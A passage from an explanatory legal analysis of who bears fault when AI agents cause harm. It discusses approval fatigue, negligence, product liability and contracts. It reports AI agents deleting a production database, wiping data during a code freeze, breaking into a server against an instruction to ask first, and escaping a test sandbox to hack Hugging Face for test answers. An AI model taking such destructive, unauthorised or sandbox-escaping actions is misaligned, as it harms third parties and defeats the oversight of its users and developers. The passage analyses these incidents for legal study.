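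Railway has a weaker defence for the deletion itself. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway added the same delay to that route within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The evidence about Cursor is one-sided, since Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane quoted Cursor's documentation, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and said a Cursor employee had admitted a critical bug in one of its safety features in December 2025. He did not say in his post whether he had set Cursor to ask him before it ran commands. If he had switched that setting off, his share of the fault would rise sharply. If Cursor ran the command despite the setting, most of his share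 would move to Cursor.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. A court should give it little weight because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, AI systems produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding what they did. One rule in the confession banned destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, and did not mention databases.

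Crane is a software founder, and he had some warning. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent made by Replit had wiped a customer's live data during a freeze on changes, against explicit instructions. Crane, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could all have learned from that case that written instructions do not reliably restrain an agent. But even if Crane had learned this, he could have done nothing in nine seconds, and he had no particular reason to suspect that a token for web domains could delete a database. The better case against him is that he left a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent backup outside Railway. Both would have been risky before AI agents existed, and neither has to do with how closely he watched the agent.

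### What people do when they are asked to approve every step

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Users soon stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Older studies cited by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggest that this happens because people monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and pay less attention to a warning each time it returns. Requests from coding agents are harder to judge than a phone app's request to use the camera. The agent picks its commands as it works, so the user must work out both what a command does and whether it belongs to the task (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

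Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 software developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so awareness of the danger does not guarantee care. The researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid survey site, so the figures may not hold for developers in general.

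Records of actual use also show supervision loosening with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let its coding agent, Claude Code, run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent and had not necessarily stopped supervising it. Interrupting works for an agent that spends an hour on the wrong approach, but it would not have saved PocketOS.

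Anthropic's August 2026 article reports the most direct test of approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making that check the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

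These figures change the Learned Hand calculation. A check that costs $1 and would be worth $10 if it always worked is worth $1.36 if it works 13.6% of the time, but only 50 cents at 5%. Users can't escape liability just by showing that they were inattentive, because the court would use the success rate of a reasonable person. Showing that nearly everybody clicks "approve" doesn't settle the matter either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for sailing without working radios, although most tugs had none. But if reasonable people also stop paying attention after dozens of requests, a long series of prompts protects nobody, and the fault lies mainly with whoever designed it.

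Users do pay attention to some requests for approval. Anthropic's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. In the company's February study, only 0.8% of actions taken through its public interface appeared irreversible. A deployer could therefore ask for approval only before irreversible actions, which is rare enough that users might still read each request, and a court could then fairly expect them to.

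Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have used the automated check by default instead of asking the user about each step. A user can hardly be called careless for not refusing a request they never saw. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so a professional who ignored that advice would be more exposed to a finding of fault than a consumer who accepted the default.

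### Does the nearest human take the blame?

The scholar Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person prosecuted over Uber's fatal test drive in Arizona, is an obvious candidate for the term.

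Experiments on blame give the idea mixed support. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

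Nguyen and colleagues then studied how people reassign blame that the law cannot place on the machine. Their 199 American participants each judged two of four invented cases in which generative AI had caused accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the business that deployed the AI and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system is not a legal person, they divided it again without the AI.

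In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. When they had to reassign that share, some of it went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers measured the shift. A larger share for the user or victim isn't always unfair. A juror might put 20% of the fault on the AI, 20% on the user and 60% on the business. Removing the AI and keeping the other two in the same proportion raises the user's share to 25%, though the juror's opinion of the user hasn't changed. The experiment shows that blame moves towards users and victims, but it can't show how much of that blame is undeserved.

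In the final round, Nguyen and colleagues explained rules such as the 50% cut-off and showed participants what each party would pay. Participants rarely changed their percentages. This could hurt a user who sues over their own loss, because a few points of misplaced blame could end the claim. Real juries may be more flexible. In an earlier comparison, Best and Donohue found that juries in states with a cut-off just above 50% were less likely to put a victim over that line than juries in states without one.

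The user's share of fault may also depend on who else is mentioned. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the human user less harshly when the account also included a developer, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. The effect was clearest when the AI had a medium degree of independence. This suggests that people compare humans with other humans, and that a user looks worst when no company is mentioned alongside them. If Z sued only Alice, Alice would have good reason to bring Company Y and the developer into the case.

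Other research is somewhat more favourable to users when companies are also involved. Nguyen and colleagues report that respondents in a study by Lima and colleagues held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, though they were also suspicious of injured people who sued. Alice might therefore do better as a co-defendant with Y than as a claimant against it.

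Crane is an imperfect example of Elish's account because he chose the tool and stored the token, although the public reaction to PocketOS seems to fit it. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that online commenters sided against him. Cooper also placed the cause on the customer's side, blaming a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token. The Tesla driver in the Florida case is an imperfect example too, having been pressing the accelerator. Elish's account fits Alice and Crane's rental customers better, since they had no practical chance to prevent the harm.

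Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. If jurors put too much of the blame on Alice, Z could then collect the defendants' whole share from Y. The rule would not protect Alice, because if jurors found her careless, Z could demand that whole share from her, or Y could pay it and seek contribution from her. The rule also would not restore any money Z lost because jurors put part of the blame on Z.

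### The case for keeping users liable

Alice chose the task and would have enjoyed the class, whereas Z had nothing to gain from her errand. It seems unfair that a person can have software act for her own benefit and leave strangers with the damage. Some members of IMDA's group also worried that users who faced no liability would have less reason to use agents responsibly. Herbosch adds that if developers had to pay whenever a user foolishly relied on an imperfect tool, they might withhold tools that do a great deal of good when used competently.

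Benefit alone does not show that somebody was careless. It is a reason for strict liability, and it also applies to Y and the developer, who earn money from every task. The incentive argument is stronger, but how much it matters depends on what the user did wrong. People can respond to the threat of liability when they choose a task, hand over a password or turn off a safeguard, because they make those decisions once and at their own pace. The threat might also make some users read approval requests more carefully than Anthropic's testers did, but it cannot give them time to react to a nine-second deletion.

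The best candidates for liability are therefore users who knowingly remove protection. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. One way to enter that mode is a command whose name includes the words "dangerously skip permissions". An engineer who uses it on a computer that holds the keys to a customer's database has made much the same informed choice as Herbosch's doctor. The case against the user is weaker if an employer made the choice. Garner Health, for example, made the automated check the default for all 550 of its employees. If an agent there deleted a patient's records without asking, the employee using it could fairly say that the company had decided how much the agent should ask.

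## What can the deployer and the developer be at fault for?

A user who was asleep, or who had nine seconds to react, rarely bears much of the fault, so a victim usually has more to gain by suing the companies behind the agent. The victim can claim for negligence or for a defective product, and many claimants plead both.

### Careless testing, release and monitoring

IMDA's group listed what each company could reasonably have done in Alice's case. The developer could have trained the model to follow users' instructions, added safeguards against illegal acts, and told Company Y about the remaining weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. Y could have tested whether the agent tended to ignore instructions or break the law, added controls if the results were poor, and given Alice better ways to oversee it. The toolmaker's software worked as intended, so the group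 could fault the toolmaker only for failing to block something specific, such as a website already known to be harmful.

The group disagreed about who should do most of this work. Some members thought developers need only guard against general risks, such as invented facts, leaked data and malicious prompts, because they cannot foresee every use of a general model. They thought the deployer, which knows the use and sets the permissions, should deal with the risks these create. Other members replied that developers have the most control over the model's basic behaviour and should build strong safeguards and tell everyone else what could still go wrong. Herbosch largely agrees with them, arguing that developers are best placed to prevent or correct faults and can spread the cost through their prices.

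Which argument is stronger depends on what went wrong. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token that was far too powerful, and Cursor or Railway could have prevented that without changing the model. Alice's agent recognised that it needed permission and went ahead anyway, which suggests a problem with training. But Y could have made the software stop the agent until it had permission, and evidently relied on the model to ask.

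Z must also show that the company owed it a duty of care. IMDA's group doubted that Y's relationship with Z was close enough, since the same reasoning might give Y a duty to the whole world. Florida's courts are more generous to claimants and find a duty wherever a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others that the defendant can control.

Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose Y skipped a safety test that had a 40% chance of revealing that the agent bypassed approvals, and Y would have fixed the problem if it had known. Z cannot show that the test would probably have prevented its $1,000,000 loss, so its claim would normally fail. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases, in which some courts compensate a patient for the lost chance of a better outcome. Z would then recover 40% of its loss, or $400,000.

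### Is an AI agent a product?

Product liability can spare a victim from investigating how carefully a company worked, but it applies only to products. The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. The definition also covers other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

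The leading American decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore bring product claims over the lack of age checks and the decision to give the characters human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a pedestrian blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver who hit him. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

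No jury heard the case. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits, including Garcia's, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expected Google and the founders to join the settlements.

Later cases have not settled the question. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media. Another judge in the social media litigation accepted a distinction much like Conway's between liability for content and liability for design, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

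OpenAI faces similar claims. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits over psychological harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause a related case over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. That order decided only whether to wait for the state courts (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). McGuireWoods still considers the status of model-generated text an open question.

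Agents should fit Conway's distinction more easily than chatbots do. Z's complaint is that software entered its servers, not that it expressed a harmful idea. An agent that sent a false accusation to someone's employer would be harder to classify. How the company supplies the agent also matters. An assistant that Y sells to thousands of customers resembles mass-produced goods, while a system that a contractor builds for one hospital resembles a service. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids this dispute by expressly counting software as a product.

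### Would a safer design have prevented the harm?

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake part, and leads to strict liability. Herbosch explains that harmful AI behaviour usually comes from training, so courts are likely to treat it as a design defect, which is harder to prove. He suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect instead. But a model's behaviour, unlike a brake part, has no blueprint to compare it with, and every copy of the model has the same fault.

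Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it left the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must also show that the alternative would have prevented or reduced the harm. The table shows how this requirement applies to three common proposals for safer agents.

| Alternative design | Alice's break-in | PocketOS deletion |
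|---|---|---|
| Software that blocks irreversible or high-impact steps until the user confirms them | Would have worked if the software recognised the break-in | Would probably have worked if the user read the request |
| Credentials limited to the task | Little help, because the agent got in without permission | Would have worked if the token could not delete data |
| A stop control | No help, because Alice was asleep | No help, because the deletion took nine seconds |

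The stop control is the easiest of these to explain to a jury, but it would not have prevented either accident. It would help with slower harm, such as an agent sending thousands of unwanted emails over several hours.

Requiring users to confirm actions is the strongest alternative in both cases, although users may approve the prompts without reading them. Y could object that a deletion is a single recognisable command, while a break-in may look like a series of ordinary requests to a website. Z could reply that Y should have confined the agent to approved sites or made it stop when a service was down. A jury would have to weigh the safety gained against the tasks the agent could no longer do.

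Some states use other tests. In California, a claimant can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated cases, argue this about ChatGPT. Alternatively, if the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second test would help victims of AI agents considerably, because only the company has the test results.

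All three alternatives in the table are mostly changes for the company that builds the agent to make, so Y is more likely than the developer to be at fault under the usual design test. To prove the developer at fault, Z would need to show that better training could have made the model ask for permission more reliably. A rival model that did much better on the same test would be good evidence.

### Was the warning good enough?

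Y warned Alice that its agent might act unexpectedly, but the warning was too general to be much use to her. IMDA's group accepted that more specific warnings are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything. Y could still have told users, for example, that the agent sometimes goes ahead without permission if they don't answer.

A claimant must usually show that a better warning would have changed what happened. In Florida, a claimant who never read the existing warning, or already knew of the danger, loses on this point. Conway allowed Garcia's claim because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. Alice could say that she would not have run the agent overnight. Z never saw Y's warning, so a better one would have helped Z only if it had changed what Alice did.

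A company generally cannot rely on a warning if it could reasonably have removed the danger itself. So even a clear warning might not protect Y from a claim that its software should have enforced the pause.

### How does fault move between the developer and the deployer?

Courts have several rules for a finished product that combines the work of different companies.

A supplier of a sound component is generally not liable when another company builds a dangerous product with it. This rule favours a developer that sells standard access to a general model. The supplier is still liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. Garcia's claim against Google survived on the second ground. She alleged that Google had invented the underlying model and supplied Character.AI with technology and computing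 infrastructure. Conway said that merely using technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. A developer whose engineers help Y build its agent is therefore more exposed than one that only sells access. In the break-in, the developer would also have to argue that its model was sound even though it disregarded a clear instruction to ask.

A manufacturer can avoid liability if someone else substantially modified its product after the sale and the change caused the harm. This defence helps a developer if the deployer retrained the model and weakened its refusals. It is much weaker if the deployer only wrote instructions and connected tools, because developers sell general models for that purpose. The proposed AI LEAD Act would make deployers liable for substantially modifying a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

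**Foreseeable misuse.** A company must expect the mistakes that people commonly make with its product, as the Florida jury evidently thought Tesla should have. This rule usually counts more against the deployer, because it knows its customers and can see how they use the agent. A developer can more plausibly say that it did not foresee a particular use, unless its own tests or user complaints had revealed it. OpenAI makes this kind of argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

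**Intervening causes.** A later act by somebody else can break the link between a company's mistake and the harm, but usually not if the company should have guarded against that kind of act. If a criminal hid instructions for a deployer's agent on a web page, the deployer could not easily blame the criminal alone. The developer might have a better defence if the deployer had switched off a safeguard that would have stopped the attack.

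The defence that the user made the decision weakens as software takes over decisions from people. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes a lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026, seeking $10.3 million. A woman who had settled a claim against the insurer had shown her lawyer's letters to ChatGPT, and its replies reinforced her distrust of him. She dismissed him and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose. OpenAI can argue that she decided to file each one. If an agent had drafted and filed them on its own, no human decision would have come between the model's output and the insurer's loss.

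**Professional intermediaries.** A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by informing the doctors who prescribe the drug. By analogy, a developer might need to warn only Y's engineers about known weaknesses. But a doctor examines each patient and chooses a treatment, while Y sells the same assistant to everyone and knows little about Alice. The analogy works better for a hospital whose doctors know a diagnostic tool's error rate. In either case, the rule applies only to complaints about warnings, so it would not protect a developer whose model was defective.

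### What if anyone can download the model?

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot watch how people use it, correct downloaded copies or cut off a dangerous customer. The deployer that runs the model takes over these tasks, so a jury would normally give the deployer most of the fault for careless monitoring.

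The developer is still responsible for what it did before the release, including its choice of training method and tests. It knew that it could not withdraw the model afterwards, which is a reason to expect more testing before release than for a model it could withdraw.

Suppose a deployer downloads a model, removes its safety training and builds an agent that breaks into Z's servers. The developer will argue that removing the training was a substantial modification. Z will reply that people often remove safety training from open models, so the developer should have foreseen it. The rules on modification and misuse conflict in this case, and the outcome may depend on how easily the deployer removed the protection and whether the developer could reasonably have made that harder. Z could also argue that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers, but that argument would condemn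 every open-weight model, and courts are reluctant to condemn a whole category of product.

Strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products commercially, so it could cover a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers, but probably not a university research group. If the developer is in another country or has no money, the deployer may be the only realistic defendant.

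Kolt's objection to control tests also applies to open models, since a developer could reduce its liability by giving control away. A jury can avoid this result by asking whether the developer took reasonable care in deciding to release the model.

### How do contracts shift the cost?

Companies use contracts to limit what they pay to their customers and to each other. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use told users not to treat its output as "a sole source of truth" and capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. Under that cap, a user paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if an agent had deleted $100,000 worth of data. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3, an open-weight model, required businesses that used it to indemnify Meta against "any claim by any third party" arising from that use.

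A contractual liability cap can override the jury's percentages. In the earlier example, Z collected its whole $1,000,000 loss from Y, which could then recover $300,000 from the developer and $50,000 from Alice. If Y's contract limits all its claims against the developer to the $60,000 in fees that Y paid that year, Y recovers only $110,000 and bears the remaining $890,000, so the clause should matter as much to any insurer of Y as the safety tests do.

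None of these terms binds Z, which never agreed to them. They only determine who bears the cost afterwards, and an indemnity is worth only as much as the party that promised it can pay. If Y is a small company and goes bankrupt, the developer may have to pay Z and recover little from Y.

Courts are more willing to enforce liability limits between companies than against consumers. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, courts presume that a clause excluding damages for physical injury from consumer goods is unfair, but they make no such presumption about commercial losses. Under the Restatement, sellers of new products likewise cannot use disclaimers to defeat claims for physical injury. Courts may also reject terms that the user had no reasonable chance to see, and many will not let a company escape liability for gross negligence. A cap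 is most likely to defeat a claim like Alice's, because her deleted data is a purely financial loss.

IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain could disclaim its risks, users, who have the least bargaining power, would bear the burden. The AI LEAD Act would stop developers from using contracts that unreasonably limit liability. Disclaimers also tend to matter less once a case reaches a jury. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), who are defence lawyers, write in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that disclaimers "fade into the background" at trial, where claimants tell a simpler story about a company that knew people would trust its product and released it too soon.

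## Who is at fault when an agent does what nobody asked for?

A negligence claim requires that someone failed to take reasonable care. In the break-in, the agent attacked Z even though Alice had told it to ask first, Company Y's terms forbade illegal tasks, and the developer had nothing to gain from the attack. IMDA's group examined each element of Z's claim to see whether anyone would have to pay.

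### The Alice case, party by party

Z must first show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. The group generally agreed that every party in the chain could broadly foresee that its carelessness might harm somebody like Z. But Singapore's courts also require proximity, a close enough relationship between the two sides, and Y had no contract with Z. The group thought proximity might still exist because developers and deployers want people to use their products on a large scale, and the public often expects them to keep fixing security flaws after release. Some members added that a company with more control over how an agent runs is closer to its potential victims.

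Neither argument establishes where the duty ends. A court could limit it by counting the steps between the agent and the victim, an idea the group raised for strict liability. Alice's link sent the agent to Z's servers, so Z is one step away, and the strangers with documents there are two. A duty to the owners of systems that an agent contacts would be much narrower than a duty to everyone.

The next element is breach. The table sets the precautions that the group considered against the facts of the case.

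| Party | Possible precautions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and tell Y about remaining weaknesses | The model disregarded a clear instruction. Its test results are unknown |
| Toolmaker | Block websites already known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | Test the agent, add controls if the results were poor, and give Alice ways to oversee it | Y gave a general warning, and its software let the agent continue without approval |
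| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and monitor it | She gave the instruction with every new task, but she was asleep |
| Z | Ordinary security, and perhaps defences against agents in particular | Z had industry-standard security |

Z's share of the fault could rise over time even if its security stayed the same. If Z knew that customers were sending agents to its site, a court might expect it to guard against them, for example with a test that keeps automated visitors out. The group thought such expectations might grow as agents become common.

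Z must also prove causation. The agent's behaviour came from a combination of the developer's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt, so each defendant can blame the other two. An event can have several legal causes, so this does not by itself defeat Z's claim. If a forced pause would have stopped the agent, Y's failure to build one caused the loss, even though a better model would also have prevented it. Dividing the fault between the defendants is harder, and the group expected it to be difficult even where Z could prove causation.

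### Foreseeing the type of harm or the way it happens

Y's best remaining defence is that nobody could have expected a booking assistant to attack a cloud provider. But courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there.

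IMDA's group applied the same distinction to a company that uses an agent to trade. The company might not foresee that the agent would steal from other people's accounts, but it would foresee that the agent could lose money through bad trades. Some members concluded that the theft was only an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm, financial loss.

This seems too simple, because bad trades lose the company's own money or its customers', while theft takes money from strangers who never accepted any risk. The more broadly a court describes the harm, the easier it is to foresee, and "financial loss" covers almost any harm an agent can cause online. The group admitted that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the method. It also thought a court could treat the attack on Z as an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from everyday errands, which would make Z's loss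 too remote.

American law draws the line better. Section 29 of the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm (2010) limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Y's liability for the break-in therefore depends on which mistake Z proves. If Y failed to test whether its agent broke the law when something blocked its path, a break-in is the kind of harm the test should have prevented. If Y's only mistake was to let the agent spend more than the limit on Alice's card, the break-in is unrelated to the risk that made Y careless.

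Some members of the group replied more generally that companies already know agents behave in unexpected ways, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. Those who build, offer or use an agent also choose how much freedom to give it, for instance by letting it control a web browser, and arguably accept the risk when they do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that any deployer ought to know about this kind of harm from published accounts of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions, and so cannot use an agent's unpredictability to deny that the risk was foreseeable.

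Every published incident strengthens this argument, because courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable company would have known at the time. A deployer whose agent broke into a server in 2024 could plausibly say that it had never heard of such a thing. That would be hard to believe in December 2026, after the incidents described below.

However, *Acting with AI*, the framework discussed below, points out that although general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care, it doesn't determine how to divide fault among several parties. Alice could also have foreseen the risk, because she had read, or could have read, Y's warning that the agent might act unexpectedly. And a company can foresee a risk, take every reasonable precaution against it and still cause harm.

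### Everyone was careful and nobody pays

The group considered the possibility that every party in the Alice case had taken reasonable care. Suppose that Y could stop all such break-ins with a monitoring system that costs $3 million a year. Without it, Y expects one break-in every ten years, with a loss of $1 million, which averages $100,000 a year. Under the Learned Hand test, Y is not careless if it does without the system, even though Z bears the $1 million loss when a break-in happens.

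Comparative fault cannot help Z here, because it only divides fault that a jury has found. If the jury finds no defendant at fault, Z recovers nothing, even under joint and several liability.

Some members of the group thought that even a careful company should have to pay, because it chose to offer a product it knew was unpredictable. This rule is called strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence while the standards for reasonable AI safety are still forming.

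Cases in which everyone was careful are probably rarer than the group's discussion suggests. Y could have used software to enforce Alice's request for approval, and Z would only need to show that such a control was reasonable and would probably have worked. The harms for which nobody is at fault are likely to be unusual ones that no affordable control would have stopped.

### The fitness class and Hugging Face

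The Australian incident, in which an agent allegedly took another customer's place in a fitness class, is the closest real equivalent to Alice's case. The user's position is weaker than Alice's because he asked for a place in a class that had already sold out, so somebody else had to lose or give up a place unless the gym added one. A reasonable person would have meant "join the waiting list", and nothing suggests that he wanted the agent to break in. But it was easier for him to foresee that somebody might lose a place than for Alice to foresee an attack on Z.

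The loss was far too small to justify a lawsuit. If agents take small things from thousands of people, negligence law may never make anybody pay.

The largest known incident involved no outside user. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

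As in the break-in at Z, the agents used illegal means to complete a legitimate task. Responsibility is much easier to divide here because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set the task. It cannot blame a careless deployer or an inattentive user, and only failings in Hugging Face's own security could reduce OpenAI's share of the fault.

OpenAI's conduct is also easier to criticise than Y's. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and tests its models. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

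Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. It also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had made only 27 incidents public. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other organisations that the agents allegedly affected, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

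The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total penalty would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, so the penalty for the deception claim could be far larger. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

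Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, filed an earlier lawsuit against OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September. It relies on California's computer crime law and asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Both lawsuits still rest on allegations. Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked, is not a plaintiff in either case, so neither is likely to determine how much it lost or how to divide the fault.

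Other officials had made demands but had not sued over the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking an explanation from OpenAI.

Anthropic has had a similar problem to OpenAI's. It announced that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during testing, according to a headline in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. After Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force warned developers on 9 October that they must report such incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face unspecified consequences. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, although legal experts doubt that existing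 law is strong enough.

### Why hacking law fits badly

The obvious law for a break-in is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. Most of its main offences require intentional access without permission, and the Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity case that only a person can commit them. The users in that case wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, but Alice wanted a place in a class and Y wanted to sell an assistant. No person intended to enter Z's servers without permission, so it is doubtful that anybody broke the law.

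Z could not sue Y or the developer under the Act for building the software carelessly, because the Act's section on civil claims excludes lawsuits over the negligent design or manufacture of software. Congress wrote the law for human hackers and left faulty products to other rules.

Some ordinary torts have the same gap because they too require intent. For example, a person who deliberately interferes with someone else's computer may be liable for trespass to goods. If a human assistant had broken into Z's servers, Z could have sued the assistant, and also the assistant's employer if the act was part of the job. Z cannot sue software, and without a liable employee, Z also loses the usual grounds for suing the employer. The law professor Gabriel Weil has pointed out that when an AI system does something that would be a crime for a human, nobody may be liable. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue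 AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, similarly observed that the law would be clear if a person had carried out the attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did.

Someone is still liable unless negligence and product claims also fail. But those claims are harder to win than a claim against a hacker, because reasonable care is no defense to hacking.

LASST hopes that California's law will work better. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" access to it, which could cover a company that launches its own agents. LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But removing that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control.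 OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

OpenAI's account helps it against a hacking claim, because a company that failed for days to notice hundreds of its own agents attacking another business may not have acted knowingly. But the same failure will make it hard for OpenAI to show that it monitored the agents with reasonable care, which hurts it against a negligence claim.

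### Tool, partner or runaway?

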